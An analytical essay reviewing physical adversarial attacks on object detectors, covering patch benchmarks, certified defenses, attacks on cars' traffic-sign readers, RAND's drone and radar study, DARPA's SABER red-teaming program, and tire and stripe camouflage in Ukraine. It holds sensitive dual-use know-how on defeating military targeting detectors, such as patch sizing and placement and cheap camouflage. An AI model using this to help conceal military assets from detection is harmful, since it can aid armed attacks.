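Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 of the patches and photographed them with a phone, collecting 540 frames from 3, 6 and 9 meters away, at various angles and five light levels. AP rose from about 60 to 85 as the distance grew to 9 meters, so the patches had lost most of their effect at that distance. Brighter light weakened them further. The defenses did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of straight ahead, where AP was 30 to 50% lower than at other angles. PAD fell behind several defenses it had beaten on image files, because it often mistook people for patches and erased them.

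The patch's apparent size matters more than the nine-meter distance, which sounds very short for a military camera. With the same lens, a patch 1.2 meters wide looks as large from 36 meters as one 30 centimeters wide does from 9 meters. A crew could fit the larger patch on a truck's roof. A drone that first spots the truck from several hundred meters away would need a strong zoom to resolve the pattern. Without it, the patch may do little more than change the roof's average color.

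### A proof that covers one patch

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) defends against a patch without locating it, by running an ordinary detector on 120 partly blacked-out copies of the image. To make the copies, the program draws 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal ones across the image and, for each line, blacks out first one side and then the other. If a patch covers the left end of a truck, a copy blacked out from the left edge to a line just past the patch contains none of it, and the detector may still recognize the truck from its right end.

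The same truck now turns up in many copies, and the program has to remove the duplicate boxes without giving the attacker a way to remove the truck. It also runs the detector on the full picture and drops any box from a masked copy that is more than 60% covered by a box from the full picture. It then merges any remaining boxes that overlap.

The proof starts with a box that the detector finds in a copy without the patch. The attacker can't influence that copy, so this box always enters the list. For example, the truck might have an area of 100 units and the box an area of 50, with 45 on the truck and 5 beside it. The program drops the box only if a box from the full picture covers more than 30 of its 50 units. At most 5 of those lie beside the truck, so the other box covers more than 25 units of the truck, and the program still reports something there. If the program keeps the box, merging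 can only make it larger. An object is certified if the detector finds a good enough box for every position where the attacker could put the patch.

The proof assumes a single patch that leaves part of the object visible, and each certificate applies to one patch size and shape. Xiang and colleagues mainly used a square covering 1% of the picture. They count an object as detected if the detector finds any part of it. The table gives the share of objects they could certify in VOC, a public collection with 20 kinds of object, for two detectors, each set to find 80% of the objects in unaltered pictures.

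| Where the attacker may put the patch | With the YOLOR detector | With the Swin detector |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 68.0% |
| Close to the object | 46.7% | 55.2% |
| Over the object | 18.0% | 22.5% |

A crew would put the patch on its truck, so the last row matters most here. On COCO, a harder collection with 80 kinds of object, the figures for that row are 15.5% and 11.7%. Two patches of half the size are even harder to defend against, because the program has to try pairs of masks, and 120 masks make more than 7,000 pairs. In a trial on 200 VOC pictures, it could certify only 5.1% of objects against two patches placed over them. The proof does not cover a pattern painted across the whole truck. *PBCAT* (2025), a paper on adversarial training for detectors, likewise criticizes most defenses against physical attacks for covering only patches, the simplest kind.

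An object without a certificate may still be detected under any attack that people try. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, ObjectSeeker reached an AP of 69.16 on the YOLOv3 detector against one strong attack, up from 32.20 with no defense. NutNet, which has no proof of robustness, reached 87.42. ObjectSeeker lowers AP on unaltered pictures by only about one point, but it runs the detector more than 120 times per picture, which requires a lot of hardware. With eight graphics processors and further optimization, it handled 25 pictures a second.

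### Why most of the patches failed on production cars

The attackers in the benchmark had a copy of the detector. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks without one on four production cars from 2023 and 2024. The cars were all from best-selling US brands, and their cameras read stop signs, speed limit signs or both. Because the cars' software is secret, the researchers computed patches against two public detectors, hoping they would also work on the cars. They used three published attacks that aim to hide a sign, and drove toward the altered signs at 5 miles per hour in a rooftop parking lot in sunny weather.

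The tests covered 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign, each tried three times. In 28 of them, the car read the sign every time. In the other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, the attack succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer. The reported rates also didn't predict which attack would do best. The attack with the highest reported rate (89.8%) failed on every car, and the one with the lowest (18.9%) produced one of the two successful combinations.

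Part of the explanation is that most of the cars remember signs. Wang and colleagues showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars responded as if the sign were still there. To hide a sign from such a car, a patch has to work at every moment of the approach, because one clear detection is enough for the car. An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that doesn't exist needs only one success. If $f_i$ is the attack's success rate in the $i$-th interval of the approach, then

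$$P(\text{hide}) = \prod_i f_i, \qquad P(\text{fake}) = 1 - \prod_i (1-f_i)$$

With five intervals and an 80% success rate in each, the attacker hides a real sign 33% of the time and gets a fake one accepted 99.97% of the time.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it also resisted all six combinations that Wang and colleagues tried on it. The patches probably failed to transfer.

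Wang and colleagues provide partial evidence on whether an attacker who knew the car's software would do better. They tested three attacks on public detectors, with the attacker having full knowledge of the detector, and then calculated the effect of the car remembering signs it had already read. Averaged over distance, the attacks hid a stop sign in 56.8%, 87.1% and 47.5% of frames. With memory included, their success rates dropped to 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2%. The third attack worked 89% of the time within 5 meters of the sign but only 3% of the time between 15 and 20 meters, so the car would have read the sign before getting close.

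Knowing the model is therefore not enough if the patch works poorly at some distance. But the designers of these attacks didn't know about the memory, so they had no reason to care about the weakest distance more than the average, and they achieved the 45.1% without optimizing for it. I think an attacker who did optimize for the weakest distance would recover a good part of the lost success, though we can't tell how much from results on public detectors. Some products are also weak. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that signs made without access to the model consistently fooled one commercial car in real driving.

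An army could give its drones a similar memory without retraining any network. A parked truck would then have to stay hidden throughout the drone's approach, although a moving one could leave the remembered spot. But memory also helps decoys. Wang and colleagues calculated that one research team's attack for faking signs succeeded 87.6% of the time with full knowledge and 64.2% through transfer, while the same team's attack for hiding signs succeeded 45.1% and 12.4% of the time.

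Filters may offset some of this. In the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng and colleagues tested a patch that makes a detector report a person where there is none. The patch worked far better on the detector it was made for than on most others, and the filters NutNet and PAD stopped it completely on all six detectors tested.

### Patches seen from above

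Overhead cameras see vehicles as small objects from changing heights and angles, which should make attacks harder. Early results conflicted. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) reports that den Hollander and colleagues cut a detector's performance by 47% with patches pasted into aerial images, and that Du and colleagues cut a detector's confidence by 25 to 85% with printed patches on or near real vehicles. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) proposes a method for hiding aircraft, which are closer to a military target. But *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) found it very difficult to transfer such attacks from digital images to real scenes. It concluded that they posed no serious threat with the models and methods of the time, though some of its tests were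 qualitative.

In 2026, Woo and Lee attacked a YOLOv3 detector, a 2018 design, that they had trained on overhead images of civilian cars and had full knowledge of. A computed patch added digitally to the cars' roofs lowered mean average precision (mAP) from 56.22 to 5.98. A random pattern of the same size lowered it to 20.01, so covering the roof without using any knowledge of the detector accounted for 36 of the 50 lost points. Woo and Lee attribute the damage mainly to the computed pattern, and their confidence figures fit that better, since the computed patch lowered confidence by 73% and the random one by 29%. Still, a crew with no copy of the drone's model might get a useful part of the effect from any odd covering, perhaps including the tires laid on parked bombers in the war in Ukraine.

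Simulated fog, rain, snow and lighting changes lowered mAP from 56.22 to 34.15 with no patch present. Woo and Lee expected training patches under the same simulated weather to make them more robust, but report that it didn't help. That is true for the detector's confidence, although the weather-trained patches lowered mAP slightly more in every position.

The best place for a patch also changed outdoors. In image files, strips on the ground around the car lowered the detector's confidence the most, by 86%. For printed patches, Woo and Lee give a table of results from three cars, filmed from about 40 meters up in a side street and 60 meters up in a car park. They credit the table to Du and colleagues, so it probably repeats the 2022 experiments and doesn't independently confirm them. In the side street, roof patches lowered confidence by 66 to 80%, while strips around the car lowered it by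 57% in one test and 25% in another. The strips depend on exact placement, and a roof patch moves with the car. In the car park, roof patches lowered confidence by 25 to 79%.

A patch can lower a detector's confidence without hiding the car. If a detector is normally 90% confident and reports everything above 25%, a patch that cuts its confidence to a third leaves it at 30%, so it still reports the car. The side-street and car-park cameras also stayed at roughly the same height, so these results don't show whether one patch keeps working as a drone approaches.

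## The RAND field study and DARPA's SABER program

Printed patches work so unreliably on real objects that armed forces may be worrying too much about them. The most detailed argument for this view comes from the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organization. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) conclude from experiments with small photographs, drone video, radar images and voice recordings that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies. DARPA has since been more cautious, calling the risk largely unknown and paying companies to measure it.

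### One hidden asset, three kinds of sensor

In RAND's scenario, the US military is the defender and searches for a valuable enemy asset using cameras, synthetic aperture radar and intercepted communications. Analysts can look at only a small part of what these sensors collect, so AI models search all of it. Another program combines the models' findings, and people check whatever the system reports. The enemy is the attacker and wants the models to miss the asset.

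The RAND team left out attacks that alter images inside the defender's computers, because an enemy who had broken into the network could do more damage in other ways. The attacker in the scenario therefore had to change something physical, such as the asset's paint or its radio transmissions. In most experiments, the team made the attacker's job easier, for example by giving it a full copy of the model. An attack that fails even with that help will probably fail in a war.

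### How much secrecy protects a model

To measure what an attacker gains from knowing the model, the RAND team trained a small network on CIFAR-10 to 73% accuracy. They attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, which changes the image in a single step. Attackers who lacked the network's weights trained a substitute network, crafted images to fool it, and used those images against the original.

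| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |
| Neither, and it trains its substitute on blurred pictures | 20% |

Secrecy made only a ten-point difference, and RAND considers even the attack made without knowledge of the target strong enough to disrupt operations. Transfer worked much better here than it did for the altered stop signs that most production cars read correctly. RAND suggests this is because CIFAR-10 pictures are so uniform that a substitute model trained on them ends up very similar to the target. The attacker could also change every pixel. An enemy that had to collect its own aerial photographs and paint a truck would do worse, but this experiment can't show by how much.

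The team also tried two defenses. In one, the defender divides its training data among several models, fields one and keeps the others in reserve in case the enemy steals it. When three models were each trained on a third of the data, the attack made without any knowledge of the models lowered their accuracy to between 10% and 12%, about the same as guessing. This is a practical problem for the game-theoretic recommendation to choose at random among detectors, because dividing a fixed supply of data makes each detector weaker.

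The other defense shuffles the pixels in a way the attacker would find hard to copy. This made attacks much less effective, but accuracy on ordinary images fell by 20%, because the network recognizes local shapes and shuffling destroys them. The team did not test the defense against an attacker who knows the shuffling, which an enemy might learn by capturing a drone.

### A Jeep in the desert

For the field test, the RAND team used a Jeep Wrangler to stand in for the valuable asset and drove it around a remote property with dense foliage and open desert. The team put patches on the Jeep and on the ground along its route, and a professional photographer filmed the Jeep from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 meters).

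The team used three detectors, two trained on overhead images of mostly urban areas and one on drone pictures of a Humvee in a desert. The attacker had full knowledge of each detector, and the team optimized one patch to work at a range of sizes. In image files, the patches reduced detection to nearly zero for all three detectors.

On the real Jeep, the patches stopped working when the drone flew above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve the patterns clearly. Even at 100 feet, the patches did not hide the Jeep from the detectors. In RAND's example frames, two of the detectors reported it as two objects instead of one, and an analyst checking those reports would still have looked in the right place.

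The field evidence is more limited than the evidence from image files because the team published example frames rather than detection rates. The detectors also had trouble with the Jeep before anyone added a patch. All three located it in most frames, but none had a class for Jeeps, and one often labeled it a building. Members of the same RAND team wrote the 2022 paper on overhead detectors, which found transfer to real scenes very difficult, so that paper does not independently confirm this result.

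RAND concludes that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work against surveillance aircraft, which film from much higher altitudes. If a three-foot-wide patch works from 100 feet, a patch filmed by the same camera from 25,000 feet would have to be 250 times as wide, or 750 feet, to appear the same size.

A surveillance aircraft, however, uses a different camera and has to zoom in until the vehicle is large enough for the detector to recognize. If a truck then appears as large as it would from 400 feet through the photographer's camera, the patch needs to be four times as wide as the one that worked from 100 feet, not 250 times. At twelve feet, it would be too wide for a Jeep but might fit lengthwise on a truck or across a tarpaulin. The defender is protected when the vehicle appears large enough for its detector to recognize but too small for the camera to resolve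 the pattern. RAND therefore recommends a model that recognizes targets at the smallest possible size.

RAND also suggests enlarging and shrinking each image, running detectors at every size and combining the results, since a patch is unlikely to work at every size. The 2024 classifier *Ensemble everything everywhere* also combined several resolutions, and adaptive attacks defeated it. Those attacks changed image files, and a printed pattern would be harder to adapt. However, RAND did not test its suggestion against an attacker who expects it.

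### One correct detection every 3.3 seconds

RAND calculates that even if a patch hid a moving vehicle from a detector in 99% of video frames, the detector would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, at 30 frames a second. RAND considers this enough for a cleverly written program to track the vehicle.

The calculation assumes that the errors in different frames are uncorrelated. Even then, 3.3 seconds is only an average. The chance of no detection in the next $t$ seconds is

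$$P(\text{blind for } t \text{ seconds}) = 0.99^{30t}$$

which is about 5% for 10 seconds. In that time, a truck driving at 50 kilometers an hour covers about 140 meters, which matters little on an empty desert road but could make it hard to pick out again in traffic.

Errors in neighboring frames are very likely to be correlated, because the frames are nearly identical. RAND's patches worked or failed depending on height, which changes slowly. If a drone films a truck for ten minutes and the detector finds it in 180 of the 18,000 frames, it still averages one detection every 3.3 seconds. But if all 180 frames come from a single six-second stretch when the patch's angle made it ineffective, the detector misses the truck for the other nine minutes and 54 seconds.

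If the detector reports the real truck in 1% of frames and a nonexistent vehicle in another 1%, half of its reports are false alarms. A tracking program can filter these out by accepting a vehicle only after, for example, three detections within five consecutive frames. But if errors are uncorrelated between frames, this filter would accept the real truck only about once every hour and a half.

Correlation helps the defender here, since six seconds of uninterrupted detections would pass the filter immediately. That would be enough for an analyst who only wants to know if there is a truck in the valley. But a drone sent to hit the truck has to detect it during the approach, so a detector that found it only in the first six seconds of a ten-minute flight would be of little use.

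### Reflectors that radar can see

Synthetic aperture radar images are difficult for people to read, so using AI to interpret them is attractive. An attacker can place corner reflectors on or near its vehicles. A corner reflector is a set of three metal plates that meet at right angles and send radar pulses back toward their source. A foot-wide reflector can have a radar cross section of 500 square meters, as much as a metal sphere 25 meters across. It appears in the image as a bright spot that can cover nearby objects.

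The RAND team tested this in simulation. They trained a detector on public radar images of ten types of military vehicle, placed on larger backgrounds, and it reached an mAP of 57. Adding a simulated reflector to the center of each vehicle lowered the mAP to 32, while reflectors placed at random in the scene had no effect. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors on the vehicles raised its mAP to 56.

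RAND calls reflectors a poor tactical choice for the attacker because the defender can retrain its detector and may send a camera to inspect a bright spot. But RAND trained and tested the new detector on reflectors in the center of a vehicle, and did not go on to test the attacker's obvious next move, which is to shift the reflector or add more. In tests on the original detector, three reflectors did the most damage when they stood close together near one vehicle. RAND also expects that a large enough reflector, or several reflectors, could hide a scene completely.

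RAND points out that radio transmitters could insert noise or false objects into a radar image and fool human analysts as well as AI, though this requires tracking the radar very accurately. An enemy with such equipment has no reason to use a pattern that fools only the model. RAND therefore infers that AI adds no new practical vulnerability to radar, apart from digital attacks. The argument is reasonable for attackers with good electronic equipment. It is weaker for a crew that has only sheet metal, because the reflectors nearly halved the detector's score until the defender retrained it.

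### Voice recordings and simple noise

In the third part of the scenario, the defender intercepts voice messages and uses one model to identify the speaker and another to transcribe the words. The RAND team used recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers to compare an adversarial attack with three simple changes to the audio.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
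| Lower volume | 75% |
| Adversarial attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Reducing the sampling rate (the number of times per second the recording captures the sound) by 10%, a change a human listener would not notice, caused a large drop in accuracy. RAND uses these results to argue that simple signal changes work better than adversarial attacks, even when the attacker knows everything about the model. However, the attack in the table was built to fool transcription, not speaker identification. When the team used it against transcription, it always succeeded, and in one example the model transcribed "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward". The comparison therefore shows that simple signal changes beat an attack aimed at a different kind of model, but not whether they would beat one built for speaker identification.

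RAND's better argument is that the transcription attack did not survive transmission. When the team sent recordings over a small radio, the received audio had so much static that the transcription model failed on altered and unaltered recordings alike. A newer attack on speaker identification, FAKEBOB, had succeeded 70 to 100% of the time when played through the air, but such tests are usually done in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. RAND still warns that attacks on voice models could be approaching practical use.

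### Combining sensors

A patch printed to fool a camera does not fool a radar, so RAND recommends combining data from different sensors (data fusion). How much this helps depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose the camera, the radar and the radio receiver detect a truck 90%, 80% and 50% of the time, with independent errors, and a patch lowers the camera's rate to 10%. Suppose also that a wooden decoy fools the camera 90% of the time and the radar 10% of the time, but sends no radio signals.

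| Object | Reported if any sensor detects it | Reported if at least two sensors detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Truck without a patch | 99% | 85% |
| Truck with a patch | 91% | 45% |
| Wooden decoy | 91% | 9% |

If the system takes a majority vote among its sensors, a patch that fools only the camera cuts the detection rate almost in half. Accepting a report from any one sensor nearly cancels the patch's effect, but then a decoy that fools only the camera succeeds just as often. RAND's experiments did not show this tradeoff because they tested only attempts to hide.

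The sensors' errors may not be independent either. RAND discusses a case with no attacker, the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner, and two of the three failed to identify the woman as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night, so a majority vote would have failed too. The software also reclassified her at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path.

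Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions even when its label changes, and US accident investigators reported that this version would have prevented the collision. RAND recommends the same approach, a running record of objects that every sensor can update. Memory also helped production cars resist altered traffic signs. But the RAND team neither built nor attacked such a system, so its case for fusion is based on reasoning and one accident.

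### Where RAND's conclusion applies

RAND shows convincingly that an enemy could not easily use a printed patch to hide a vehicle from high-altitude surveillance, especially when the surveillance combines several kinds of sensor with a human analyst. The team also reports that it could not reproduce some published attacks, and suspects that their designers picked their best examples. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories later cited the study to support the same concern. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, add that an enemy with access to the computers often has more practical ways to attack AI than computing gradients, such as tampering with the model's files.

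Extending the conclusion to military AI in general is harder. RAND left decoys for future work because of its sponsor's preferences and limited time and resources. The results for fake traffic signs suggested that decoys may be the easier kind of attack. But RAND notes that each decoy the defender recognizes becomes training data for the next version of the model.

The attacker in the study also never responds to a defense. RAND argues that the defender can easily retrain its model against any attack it discovers, and that each attack therefore works only once. But RAND acknowledges that discovering an attack is difficult when its success leaves no visible evidence. Someone who inspects the wreck of a decoy can tell that it was fake, but a truck that the detector missed drives on. Retraining against one pattern also may not stop the next one, as the hardened Go programs showed.

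Finally, the scenario concerns surveillance from far away, while attack drones now fly to within meters of their targets, where the camera can resolve a pattern that would be useless from high altitude. Even then, the pattern may not protect the truck crew. If a patch works only within 30 meters, roughly the 100-foot limit in RAND's test, a drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers that distance in about 1.1 seconds. By then, a program that has followed the truck throughout the approach could hold its course. The crew would need a pattern large enough to work from farther away.

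### What DARPA tried first

In 2019, DARPA started Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a program that sought defenses against broad classes of attack instead of one attack at a time. Its best-known products are testing tools, including Armory, a platform for running attacks and defenses under the same conditions, and APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches in real scenes. GARD also supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defenses that IBM had started.

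Good testing tools are valuable in a field where so many defenses looked strong only because their designers had tested them against weak attacks. But these tools are not the general defense DARPA wanted, and nothing in the later benchmarks comes close to one.

### SABER attacks finished systems

DARPA's newer program aims to find out how much damage attacks would do in the field. Its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes a red team (a group that plays the enemy) that will attack AI-equipped ground vehicles and drones in realistic exercises. On the program's web page, DARPA says the operational risks are "largely unknown" because researchers have mostly tested attacks under controlled conditions.

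The call for proposals treats laboratory results as an upper bound on how well attacks work, because researchers often have full access to the model and control its input. But a defense's published robust accuracy is likewise an upper bound on how well the defense works. Laboratory tests can therefore overstate both the threat from attacks and the protection from defenses, and only field tests can show which error is larger for a given system.

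Few such tests exist, but DARPA's strongest statement on this goes too far. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), the program manager's slides for bidders, claims that red-teaming of AI under operational conditions "does not exist". Yet *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial* (Cooper, 2024) reports that the US, Britain and Australia tested autonomous ground vehicles in South Australia in late 2023 against simulated attacks on their optical sensors and navigation. A Pentagon official called this "rigorous red teaming". Cooper doesn't mention adversarial patterns, so the trial may have involved only jamming and dazzling. DARPA's call for proposals says more cautiously that no well-developed capability exists. Because DARPA is seeking proposals, it also has some interest in describing the gap as large.

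SABER has two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle as it crosses rough terrain to a goal. In the second, the red team tries to make drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The drones use AI so they can continue when jamming cuts the link to the pilot.

The ground vehicle will probably have ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, a laser scanner and radar. The drone will probably have only the cameras, and Bastian lists its thermal camera as optional. There are therefore far fewer sensors to fuse on the drone, which is also the system that may have to finish a strike without a pilot.

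The red team starts without passwords or a copy of the model. It may break into the computers to get the model, jam sensors or put printed patterns in the field. It may also tamper with the training data, for example so that a model works on the test range but fails in a particular kind of terrain. RAND excluded attacks through the network, but an enemy could steal a model that way and then use it to design a printed patch that fools it.

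DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the exercises will compare different levels of access, from full knowledge to none. This should extend RAND's first experiment, on the value of secrecy, to real military systems. The FAQ also states that SABER is "not interested in defense", although the red team will share what it learns with the systems' owners.

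In one of the published questions, a bidder refers to the ground vehicles as those of RACER, DARPA's program for off-road autonomy. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes an exercise at Fort Knox in which four of these vehicles moved and detected simulated threats by themselves, while a person had to approve any shot. SABER's main measure, how much a vehicle is slowed down, would not show whether a decoy could lead that person to approve a shot at the wrong target.

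### How SABER keeps score

The program rates the red team by a single number:

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

$P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of the attack on a common scale, and the weights $\theta$ sum to one. The goal is to raise $R$ by 40% between the first and last experiments of each exercise.

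For example, an attack might slow a vehicle from 20 to 12 kilometers an hour, so that $P$ is 0.6. If $T$ is 0.5, $C$ is 0.4 and the weights are equal, $R$ is 2. Halving the time and cost raises $R$ by 43%, to about 2.86, even though the vehicle is no slower. $R$ is higher for quicker, cheaper attacks, which makes sense because an enemy would prefer them too. But a commander who wants to know whether the vehicle will arrive needs $P$ by itself.

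### Contracts and schedule

DARPA planned to start SABER in November 2025 and finish two years later, but the contracts came later. HigherGov's procurement record *HR001126CE030* (2026) lists 51 bids and a contract of up to $3.9 million for BAE Systems, running from February 2026 to January 2028. Military Aerospace's *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a second contract, for Lockheed Martin, of $4.7 million. In May 2026, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks. Together the three contracts are worth up to about $12.6 million.

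SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a plan for four months of preparation, then nine months on ground vehicles, nine on drones and a final period for writing up the lessons. If the schedule started with BAE's contract, the red team would have taken its baseline measurements on the ground vehicle in June 2026 and run its second experiment in August. The drone exercise would last from March to November 2027.

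No results appear to be public as of October 2026, and many may never be released. Participants in the exercises need a SECRET clearance, and DARPA must approve anything the contractors want to publish.

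## Tires on bombers and striped trucks in the war in Ukraine

SABER may eventually measure how well physical attacks work on military AI. Meanwhile, Russia appears to have tried two ways of fooling targeting software with cheap materials in the war in Ukraine. It began laying old tires on parked bombers in 2023, and some of its trucks appeared in black and white stripes in May 2026. No measurement of either method's effect seems to be public, so the evidence consists of photographs, a few official remarks and a lot of expert guesswork.

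### Tires at Engels

In late August 2023, satellite images of Engels-2, a Russian bomber base about 480 kilometers from the Ukrainian border, showed objects on top of the planes that sharper images revealed to be tires. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* reported tires on the fuselages of at least five Tu-95 and three Tu-160 bombers, and on part of the wings of some Tu-95s.

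The War Zone, a military news site, inferred the tires' purpose mainly from the timing. Ukraine had just modified its Neptune anti-ship missile to hit targets on land, and had used that version in Crimea on August 23. A Ukrainian official told the site that the missile flies to a set location by satellite navigation, then searches with an infrared camera for a match to a stored picture. Missiles of this kind generally abort if they find no match, and tires could break up a bomber's outline in infrared. Cruder drones had attacked Engels-2 repeatedly before, and no tires had appeared then. However, the missile's reported range of about 400 kilometers was too short to reach the base, so on this explanation Russia would have been preparing for a longer-range version.

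Matching a stored picture can be much simpler than running a trained neural network, so even a clear success against the Neptune would be weak evidence that tires fool learned detectors. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, addressed those detectors at a think-tank event in September 2024. She said that with tires on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

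The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) treats an official's remarks as confirmation of Russia's motive. In the remarks quoted, she described only what tires do to computer vision models in general. She gave no error rate and mentioned no weapon that had missed a bomber.

Covering bombers with tires has drawbacks. Ground crews have to take the tires off before each flight and put them back afterwards. Tires also burn well, so a small drone could start a fire that destroys a plane it would otherwise only have damaged.

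### Who steered the drones in June 2025

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian air bases with drones it had smuggled into Russia and launched from containers on trucks. They were first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot normally steers using video from the drone's camera. Some of the planes they attacked had tires on them. SOFX, a military news site, published a frame of the SBU's footage that shows a plane partly covered with tires, and The Moscow Times (2025) reports that drones targeted an An-12 cargo plane with tires on its wings.

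Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) compares the footage with satellite images from before and after the attack, and finds 12 aircraft destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. One of the 12 was an An-12, so the drones probably destroyed at least one tire-covered plane. (The Security Service of Ukraine's *June 1, 2025* claims 41 destroyed aircraft, while hromadske's *Ukraine's SBU releases drone footage of Spiderweb strikes on Russian strategic aircraft* gives the same number for aircraft destroyed or damaged.)

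The drone strikes would be evidence against the tires' effectiveness only if software had been used to find the planes. According to Janes, the drones ran ArduPilot, a free autopilot program that can fly to preset points and connect to a distant pilot over the mobile phone network. Janes thinks the operators probably took manual control near the targets. The SBU says that some drones lost their signal and continued "using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route", and that their warheads went off on contact with a designated target.

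A human pilot can still recognize a plane with tires on it, and an autopilot flying to preset coordinates doesn't need to recognize anything. Tires could have affected only drones that lost the link to the pilot and then used a vision model to find the plane. The SBU's phrase "some drones" doesn't indicate how many did this, or whether any of them flew at a tire-covered target.

Some drones may well have carried such a model. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) cites reports that the SBU used old Russian planes in museums as training data, so that the drones would hit weak spots. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua calls this likely and describes a small onboard computer connected to a webcam. A model trained only on bare museum planes might have had trouble recognizing planes covered in tires, but the SBU had plenty of time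 to add tires to the training images. Pictures of the tires had been public for 21 months, and the SBU had spent more than 18 months preparing.

### Stripes on the supply roads

By the spring of 2026, Ukraine was using the Hornet, an American-made polystyrene attack drone, against trucks far behind the front. According to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, the drone reportedly costs $6,000, and its software may flag an object on the operator's screen. Once the operator selects the object, the drone flies into it without further steering, so one person could supervise several drones. Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026), a Lithuanian article that draws on The Telegraph, adds that the drone's developers trained it on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment, and that it communicates through Starlink satellites to resist jamming. The monitoring group Tochnyi identified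 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May.

At the end of that month, the Ukrainian channel Exilenova+ published a photo of a Russian military truck painted with black and white stripes. More photos followed within days. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* describes two patterns on Ural and KamAZ trucks, one of roughly straight stripes and one of leaf-like swirls. The paint covers nearly everything, including the wheels.

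The explanation that the stripes are meant to confuse drones comes from pro-Russian bloggers and outside experts. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government program for military technology, told RFE/RL that Russia keeps trying new camouflage and that Ukraine is "continuously adapting too". He declined to give specifics and said that a human always authorizes strikes.

Experts disagree about whether the stripes could work at all. They resemble dazzle camouflage, which the British navy introduced in 1917 to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed. Defense Express, a Ukrainian military site, argues that such patterns make no sense against drones because machine vision works differently from an old naval rangefinder. UNIAN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати техніку "під зебру"* reports the site's view that whoever painted the trucks misunderstood the original idea.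 Some Russian military bloggers were also unimpressed. One channel joked that the paint would help only if the trucks drove in a herd of zebras, according to iDNES.cz's *Rusové nasadili na frontě „zebrovozy“. Věří, že kamufláž je ochrání před drony*.

Defense Express is right about the rangefinders, but the stripes don't need to work as they did in 1917. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes a truck "out of distribution", meaning it no longer looks like the pictures the model was trained on. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy also expects the paint to affect any detector that wasn't trained on such patterns. He adds that military detectors have to be narrow, because a model trained on military buses must not mark school buses. A detector that relies on dark green paint or the "Z" symbol to tell military trucks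 from civilian ones is also easier to fool by repainting the truck.

In digital tests by Woo and Lee, a random roof pattern caused most of the drop in mAP that a computed pattern did. This suggests that the effect could be substantial for some detectors.

### Why the cheap method makes sense

The tires and stripes are deliberate distribution shifts. Computing an adversarial patch requires a copy of the detector or a good substitute for it, and nothing in the published photographs suggests that anyone computed a pattern for the trucks. The stripes look hand-painted and follow a century-old idea, and the ground crew arranged the tires as they chose.

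Such a shift has advantages over a computed patch. To get the extra effect of a computed pattern, a truck crew would need the drone's model, a way to print or paint the pattern accurately, and a new computation whenever the model changed. The stripes need only two cans of paint, and they are broad enough for a camera to resolve at distances where the fine detail of a printed patch blurs to gray.

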